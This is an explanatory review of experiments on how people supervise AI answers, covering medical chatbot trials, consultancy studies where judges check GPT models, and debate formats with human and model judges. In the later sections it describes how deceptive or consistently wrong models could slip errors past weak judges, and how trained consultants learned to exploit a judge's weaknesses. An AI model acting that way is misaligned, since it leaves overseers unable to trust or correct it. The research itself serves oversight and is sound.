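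Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without knowing what the writers had in mind. Participants named the conditions correctly if they included at least one from that list.

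Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, mentioned to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The three models could identify the condition almost every time on their own, but participants using any one of them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, which used web search instead, chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

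Correct answers were lost during the conversation and, to a greater extent, between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario but only about 69% of the time in conversation. They mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from what the chatbot had told them.

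Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user later supplied more in only seven of those. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

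*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and the tidy case in a benchmark. Doctors normally close this gap by taking a history, since patients may not know which symptoms matter. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and history alone led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients.

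### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then tested whether exam scores could have predicted these failures. They selected 236 multiple-choice questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% that human candidates need to pass. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than participants' score on conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their score on actions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

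Exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people got right. The evidence for this is weaker than for the gap in scores, because some scenarios had very few matching exam questions (ten on brain haemorrhage and six on tinnitus), and a score based on six questions is mostly noise. The exam questions also differed from the scenarios, whereas *ChatBench* compared solo and assisted accuracy on the same questions.

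Simulated patients were no better as a substitute for real people. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. In 26 of the 30 combinations, it chose the right action either every time or never, while real people's choices varied. These results resemble those of the *ChatBench* simulator before fine-tuning, but Bean and colleagues did not train their simulator on human conversations, so it is unclear how much that would have helped.

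### Newer models and trained users

The medical trial ran from August to October 2024. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes OpenAI's reply that its current models are much better at health questions than the since-retired model used in the trial. It also quotes Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, who points out that people may describe invented symptoms differently from their own.

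Exam scores have risen. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% of 1,273 questions correctly. But exam scores predicted users' results poorly in 2024, so the higher scores don't show whether users now do better.

No repeat of the trial with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Oxford team plans one in other countries and languages. A larger trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, has finished. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared a chatbot with ordinary web search, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

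People with some training can gain much more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits them, so they may avoid both losses in the Oxford trial.

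An experimenter can also remove the first loss by giving the model the question directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered a multiple-choice question alone and then saw a model's answer to it. Their accuracy rose, but they relied on some wrong answers.

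## Law, surgery and Lojban: people judging a mostly correct model

In the 2022 experiment, people could combine their own knowledge with what the assistant told them. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how well people judge a model when they know little of the subject themselves. For *Confirmation bias*, the 2025 paper that also reanalysed the 2022 transcripts, they ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language whose grammar is based on formal logic.

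### Questions where agreeing scores 75%

Every question had two options. The researchers took the law and surgery questions from study guides and kept only the correct option and one wrong one. For Lojban, participants in the first study chose between a grammatical sentence and a scrambled version of it, and those in the second study chose the better of two translations of an English sentence.

The researchers selected the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them in each subject. A participant who always agreed with the model would therefore score 75%. Supervision improves on the model's accuracy only if participants score above this always-defer baseline. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

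Participants' own knowledge could not raise the score much. In the first study they got 55% right before talking to the model, or 10% after correction for chance. If they had kept the answers they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, the selective-deference formula from the section on the 2022 experiment would give 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75, or 77.5%. They would have had to catch the model's mistakes to do much better.

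### Study 1: questioning GPT-3.5

The first study had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each answered one question per subject. The model had got three of these questions right and one wrong. Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with the model, and then gave new probabilities. An answer counted as correct if the participant gave the correct option a probability above 50%.

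Unlike the ChatBench participants, they could paste in the question or send it to the model with a button. They could not search the web. The instructions included tactics from the 2022 experiment, such as resetting the chat and asking about each option separately. Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. Its introduction to the study names GPT-4, but according to the methods section and appendix, participants talked to GPT-3.5, which also wrote the arguments and set the 75% baseline. The shorter version of *Confirmation bias* published at the AAAI conference in 2026 also names GPT-3.5 and describes the study as preliminary.

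| Group | Accuracy after chatting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 69% | 65% to 73% |
| Arguments for both options | 73% | 69% to 77% |
| All participants | 71% | 68% to 74% |
| Always agreeing with the model | 75% | – |

Talking to the model helped people, but they would have done better by simply accepting its answers. Promising some of them a £6 bonus if their questioning strategy proved useful to another AI made no significant difference.

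Participants were much less accurate on questions the model had got wrong than on those it had got right. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they answered about 82% of the other 576 correctly. They therefore corrected 72 of the model's errors but missed about 103 questions that it had got right. Some of those misses may have been people who stayed at 50%, which counted as wrong.

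Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations to see how participants had succeeded. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer in the chat, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. The remaining 12 included lucky guesses and cases where participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Participants therefore caught an error by questioning the model in about 40 of 192 cases, or 21%.

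Those 20 conversations also make the baseline less exact. GPT-3.5 may likewise have argued for the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly beforehand, so a person who always deferred to its answers in the chat might not have scored exactly 75%.

The arguments for both options did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but they helped on the questions the model had got wrong. If they had no effect on the other questions, the 4-point overall difference between the groups would mean a difference of about 16 points on the quarter the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare the groups on those questions. They had planned to test whether the arguments made people better at trusting right answers more than wrong ones, and they found no significant effect.

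The arguments did make people less trusting in general. The researchers measured trust in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives to the model's answer. The average shift towards that answer was 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them. Someone who started at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

The more cautious group did worse on another average measure. The group without arguments gave probabilities closer to the truth overall, because they were more confident in a model that was usually right.

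### Study 2: twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study had only the model's output to rely on, and spent a median of about seven minutes per question. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers who had already completed a short trial of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 36 of them correctly and 12 incorrectly.

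Participants all saw the same answer from GPT-4, with its step-by-step reasoning, and could not chat with it. They gave their probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of web research. They could not use other chatbots, and the researchers had reworded the questions so that a search would not turn up the originals.

Half of the participants also received guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 chose the sentence with the verb *klaku*, because it took the other verb, *krixa*, to mean "scream". Its guidance gave high priority to looking up both verbs and lower priority to checking the grammar.

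| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and guidance | 73% | 6 |
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 4 |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 |

The guidance did not help. With about 53 people in each of the two main groups, the 95% interval for its effect runs from roughly −3 to +1 points, so the study would probably have detected even a modest benefit on these questions. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 per correct answer and could stop before the 20 minutes were up if they had reached a conclusion.

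The guidance also made people more doubtful of GPT-4's correct answers without making them more doubtful of its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was right, people with guidance moved less towards its answer than people without it, but when it was wrong, the two groups moved equally far.

One likely reason is that much of the guidance was poor. Experts in each subject reviewed it for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The share was only 55% even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Surgery had the highest share of useful suggestions (10 of 18) and Lojban the lowest (4 of 18). When a model misses the deciding point in a question, its guidance is unlikely to direct people to it. Better guidance, perhaps from a different model, might have given a different result.

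The results of the ten people who worked without AI help are the most surprising, but also the least certain. The 95% interval for their average score is about 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. If a fifth of the 106 had been as good at research as those top two, about 20 should have scored that high, but none did. A fifth is a very rough estimate because it comes from only ten people, but the result suggests that seeing the answer may have held some good researchers back.

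The standard deviations also suggest that most participants who saw GPT-4's answer followed it. If they had always agreed with it, they would all have scored exactly 75%. Compared with people who worked alone, the standard deviation was a third as large for people who saw only the answer and half as large for people who also had the guidance.

Recchia and colleagues also trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of web research by the two best performers, but it did no better on similar questions than when asked directly.

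### Growing confidence in wrong answers

In both main groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. Here, people already believed that GPT-4 was probably right. Recchia and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

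An average over all the questions would have hidden the problem. Across all questions, participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so participants would also have improved on average if they had come to trust it more by the same amount on every question. They did show some discernment, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

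Participants' written comments suggest how the research misled them. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as support for it. One participant, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another worked through GPT-4's guidance to see whether the results agreed with the model's answer, and stopped after finding that they did.

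This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident in the model, and research contradicts 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. A person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70), or 81%. But confidence should fall to zero for the 30% of wrong answers that research contradicts, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In general, people who weigh evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. The participants became more confident in them, so they must have misjudged the evidence or met evidence that was unusually misleading.

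Confirmation bias would explain the misjudgement, but so would a lack of expertise. A layperson who reads about the exceptions to the hearsay rule may wrongly conclude that one applies, regardless of the model's answer. There were also only 12 such questions. All were chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong, and a source that led GPT-4 to a wrong answer could do the same to a person. The best way to separate these explanations would be to have a larger group research the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. If confirmation bias is the cause, that group should be right more often.

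Recchia and colleagues also worry about what they call implicit consultancy, in which nobody shows the judge an answer. A judge who knows what a model has claimed, or can guess what it would claim, may lean towards that claim before the supervision begins. Their example is an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says that it shares human goals. The evaluator knows that the model is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the answer is yes. The researchers suggest reproducing this in experiments by showing some judges the model's default answer first. Neither of their studies tested implicit consultancy, because all participants in the main groups either talked to the model or read its answer.

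### How far the results carry

Catching an error is unusually valuable in the two-option format, because a judge who rejects one option has chosen the other. On an open question, a judge who correctly rejects the model's answer may still not know the right one. The two-option format also lets a judge score well by luck, because someone who distrusts the model for no good reason will be right whenever it is wrong. A high score on the questions the model got wrong therefore does not by itself prove skill.

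Both models date from 2023, and current ones would probably get many more of the questions right. The 75% comes from the selection of questions, so an experimenter could reproduce it with a newer model and harder questions. It is less clear whether the same weaknesses would help people catch the newer model's errors. Many successful participants in the first study relied on GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, and a model that is consistently wrong, or deliberately deceptive, would give them fewer contradictions to notice. Neither model was trained to defend wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such training could also make errors harder to catch.

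The AAAI version limits its conclusions to the simple methods it tested and notes that expert judges might show less bias. It also recommends open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer, as the baseline for other methods. At the time, the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method had beaten that baseline.

### Two judges who both score 75

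Comparing a judge with the always-defer baseline shows whether the judge makes the final answers more accurate, but not whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right. One judge always agrees with it. Another catches 10 of its 25 errors but also rejects 10 of its right answers. Both judges finish with 75 right answers, although the second rejected 40% of the model's wrong answers and only 13% of its right ones.

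| Judge | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75 |
| Checks the answers | 65 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 75 |

The first judge adds nothing to what the model said, so an expert reviewer wouldn't know which answers to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that human raters could also end up adding nothing if an assistant hands them the answer with a persuasive explanation. The second judge provides useful information, because half of the 20 rejected answers are wrong, compared with 15 of the 80 accepted ones (19%). If an expert reviewed only the 20 rejected answers, the final score would rise to 85.

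The general relation is simple. Let m be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of its errors that the judge catches. With two options,

$$\text{accuracy} = m\,a + (1-m)\,c$$

A judge beats the always-defer baseline only if this is greater than m, which means that

$$\frac{c}{1-a} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

With a model that is right 75% of the time, the judge has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. In the first study, participants rejected about 37.5% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, a ratio of 2.1, so they fell short. With a model that is right half the time, the same two rates would have given a score of 60% and beaten the baseline by 10 points. (People would probably trust such a model less, so the rates themselves might change.)

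The required ratio rises to 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and to 19 at 95%. As models improve, a judge with the same ability to spot errors will compare less well with simply accepting the model's answers. A low score is a good reason not to let the judge overrule the model, but it is only weak evidence that the judge has nothing to contribute.

### Reporting the two rates separately

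The remedy is to report accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Both figures are necessary, because a judge who rejected everything would catch every error. A useful summary is the rejection rate for wrong answers minus the rejection rate for right ones. This difference is zero for anyone who always agrees, always disagrees or tosses a coin. It is 27 points for the second judge above and about 20 for the participants in the first study.

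Studies count such errors in different ways. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested ways to make people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts, defines over-reliance as missing an error and under-reliance as doubting or correcting something that has no error. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares people with and without help, and counts only the extra mistakes people make when the assistant helping them is wrong.

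The amount of over-reliance measured depends on the definition. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people missed 120 of the model's 192 errors, and all 120 count as over-reliance under the first definition. But people scored 55% alone, so if their unaided accuracy was the same on those 192 questions, they would have got about 86 wrong anyway. Under the second definition, the model's influence caused only about 34 of the mistakes. An experiment therefore needs an unaided group answering the same questions, as well as separate figures.

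In Jain and colleagues' study, raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its verdict was right about 60% of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts scored up to 86% when it was right, compared with 71.3% without help, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the average alone would suggest that the explanations had little effect.

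Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, this help no longer raised their accuracy, and seeing the fact-checker's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered it.

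An average can also make assistance look better than it is. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the model's two most likely answers scored 38.3% on the questions it was least certain about, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. They did so mainly by accepting its correct suggestions, and they tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

People do not always defer to the model, though. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who used an AI assistant to check court cases against a list of legal requirements. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. The two results do not conflict, because checking a case against a stated requirement is probably easier than researching an unfamiliar branch of law in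 20 minutes.

Separate figures require enough wrong answers. Estimating the share of errors caught to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong answers, so a model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 1,900 questions. Recchia and colleagues selected questions to get enough wrong answers. Experimenters can also assign the model a wrong answer to defend on half of the questions, as in consultancy, but the judge then has much less reason to defer to the model, because it is no longer usually right.

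## Debates over two given answers

Debate, unlike consultancy, gives the judge a case for each of the two answers. Experiments with this format found no benefit in 2022 but clear gains by 2024, and most used the same reading test, QuALITY. The size of the measured gains depends on what the judge lacks and on what the researchers compare debate with.

### Turning an item into a debate

The experimenter turns a four-option item into a debate by keeping the correct answer and one wrong answer and assigning each to an advocate. The advocates can read and quote from the whole story, while the judge sees it only briefly or not at all. In the later experiments, a program or the interface marks genuine quotations so the judge knows which words appear in the story.

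*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they see a chance to make money. One debater quotes a woman's plan to build a community and have many children, while the other quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made. Both quotations come from the story, so the judge must decide which one answers the question.

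In this design, the experimenter knows the right answer, and the advocates know more than the judge. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't answer from general knowledge. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began 91% of the time with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

The design also removes much of what makes real disagreements hard to settle. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. The design also leaves out partly right answers, and a judge who thinks both sides are wrong cannot say so. If an experimenter mistakenly kept only Mercury and Jupiter from the planet item, both wrong, the judge would still have to choose one.

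Some unclear questions still get through. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated 10% of the answer keys as fully arguable and another 3% as wrong, so a judge could expect to score at most about 92.5%. On unclear questions, the judge has to guess what the question writer meant. If a real user were asking, the right reading would depend on why they wanted to know.

### Two null results in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest version of these debates. Fourteen freelance writers argued for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The judges, 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

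Judges' accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had chosen the distractor, 72% to 74% with the quotations added, and 68% to 72% with both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped because clicking on one took the judge to the right part of the story, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

More time would probably not have changed this, since half of the judges' answers came within 70 seconds in every condition. Mistrust may have contributed, as 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments, some after being misled. Parrish and colleagues also suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently and so didn't point out the flaws in each other's cases.

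Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which ten writers added a reply to each argument. The 16 judges were the better half of a group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement, could again see the story and quotations, and could abstain.

Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments and 72.2% after the replies. When the payment rules encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant.

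### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

Instead of a time limit, judges faced a small penalty for each extra round. Their score was

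$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they extended the debate. A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1. One who reaches 90% on the correct answer after two extensions scores about −0.25, but one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.4. The rule therefore rewards judges for reporting honest doubt and for stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

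Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. In consultancy, the average judge scored −1.24 on the formula above and would have done better by saying 50% at the start. Although these judges were usually right, they lost about as many points on confident mistakes as they gained on correct answers.

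Michael and colleagues read the roughly two dozen mistakes that judges made in each format. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater would have had an incentive to quote that evidence. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater did not make good use of the available evidence, and in a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides.

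When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Some of the 10-point difference between the two formats could therefore come from who was judging and arguing.

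### More persuasive models

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a positive result using copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy picked the most persuasive. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words, and judges never saw the story. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, who each received 47 questions in the final test.

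| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge with the full story scored 92.5%. The share of the gap that debate closed is

$$\frac{\text{debate} - \text{no help}}{\text{full story} - \text{no help}} = \frac{76 - 48}{92.5 - 48} \approx 0.63$$

Debate therefore gave model judges a little over 60% of the benefit of reading the story. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. They answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were correct.

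Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, by changing the model and the number of versions of each argument it chose from. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters for training because a developer without an answer key can reward a model only for convincing the judge.

### When the judge lacks skill

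Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters only one kind of advantage, which is extra information. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared tasks with hidden articles to what they call closed questions, where the judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability. The closed questions came from MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, a set of school mathematics problems and PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debater, and four models served as judges.

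When the judges couldn't see the article, three of the four did better with debate than alone. The weakest, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate. Every judge did best when it read the article itself.

On the closed questions, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over no help mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than without help (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. A modest gain for one of four judges is weak evidence that debate helps on such questions.

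Quotations can give a judge text it has not seen, but they cannot make up for a lack of skill. On a closed question, a debater can point to the faulty step, but the judge needs some of that skill to recognize the fault. In PrOntoQA, the judge reads a set of rules and facts (such as "Fae is a cat") and chooses between two chains of reasoning, one of which contains statements with "is" and "is not" swapped. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on this test that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

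Debate may also help less on closed questions because the judge already knows some of the answers, whereas a judge without the article has little information. Developers also train models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours the judge working alone. Some training in judging might therefore improve the results for debate.

Ambiguous questions also led to mistaken judgements. In six of 12 mistaken judgements on TruthfulQA, the question had more than one natural reading, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing a reading that favoured it. The filters that Khan and colleagues applied to QuALITY would have removed many such questions.

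### Training debaters to win

The model debaters in these studies were instructed to argue. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though the consultants were right in only half of cases. To reduce this bias, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on judgements from the two earlier studies.

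At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the program played out the debate after each one. The average confidence that the judge ended up with became that speech's reward, r. The program then turned the two rewards into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the judge is 70% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is 80%, regardless of the answer key. A small difference in reward gives a target close to 50%, so the model learns little from speeches that work about equally well.

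Judges were 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants in the same way did not make judges more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted 70% less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters' success with the training judge correlated strongly with their success with a different judge, GPT-4o (0.98). The correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned to exploit the training judge's weaknesses.

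Arnesen and colleagues then added two intermediate formats, which help to explain why debate works.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gain comes from hearing a case for each answer and comparing the two directly. Only the last 2 points could come from letting the advocates reply to each other, and those may reflect the debaters' different training. One-round debates, in which neither side can reply, gave judges the same accuracy as two-round debates.

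### Why the results changed

Later experiments with models count against the most obvious explanation for the change from null to positive results, which is that the exchanges were longer. Parrish and colleagues' judges read one or two fixed speeches, while Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters for as long as they liked. But Khan and colleagues found that additional rounds did not help model judges and that human judges did no better when they could ask questions. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Interaction may still matter with skilled human debaters, since the later experiments did not use them.

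Evidence from the story seems to matter more than arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were most accurate when they saw only checked quotations, less accurate when they saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they saw only arguments, because an advocate could then invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. This agrees with the 2022 studies, where quotations helped and arguments didn't.

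The two sets of studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments and quotations with judges who had the same kind of quotations and could search the story. The later studies compared debate with a single advocate, or with giving judges no information. In Khan and colleagues' study, even a list of quotations from both sides, without arguments, would probably have beaten those alternatives by a wide margin.

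The null and positive results are therefore compatible. Debate can bring out evidence a judge could not otherwise see, but these experiments provide little sign that the arguing itself adds much. A direct test with people would give one group of judges the full debate and another only the quotations the debaters chose, with the story hidden from both.

### What to compare debate with

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who trusts every consultant scores only 50%. If the model instead chose its own answer and was right 75% of the time, the same judge would score 75%.

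Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with consultants nearly as often. According to Arnesen and colleagues, it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, a judge rejects 10 of every 100 answers. Half of the consultants defend wrong answers, so even if all 10 rejections are correct, the judge catches only 10 of 50 errors and scores 60%. The actual consultancy score of 54% therefore mainly reflects how rarely the judge disagreed with consultants.

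Simply trusting the model's own answer is a much harder standard for debate to beat. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and a model with the story could answer 92.5% of the questions correctly. A judge who accepted such a model's answers would have scored about that, well above the 76% that model judges reached with debate and probably above the 88% that people reached.

That comparison is unfair in a different way, because it assumes the model tries to answer correctly. Researchers study debate for cases where a model might not try to, and blindly trusting the model would then fail completely.

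Kenton and colleagues looked at both possibilities by sorting their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept the cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles and 84% of the closed ones. Judges mostly accepted the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, where another copy of the model argued against that choice, judges caught many more errors but also rejected more right answers.

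Open consultancy gave the higher overall accuracy on the questions with hidden articles. The same trade-off appeared in the last section, where a judge who checked the answers scored no higher than one who always agreed. The better format depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm an uncaught error would do.

### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models and a weak judge, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any real method of oversight, even though it involves no oversight.

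They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, because a lying advocate is as likely to be believed as a truthful one. A negative score would mean that a lying advocate is more likely to be believed.

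The two probabilities, p_T and p_F, usually don't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. They do in a debate where both sides are copies of the same model and speak at the same time. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so p_F is 1 − p_T and the metric depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 argued, and the Claude models had a calculator in some runs. For the calculations, they replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score, which avoids infinite values. As printed in their paper, this score simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

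| Format | Score difference | Average probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
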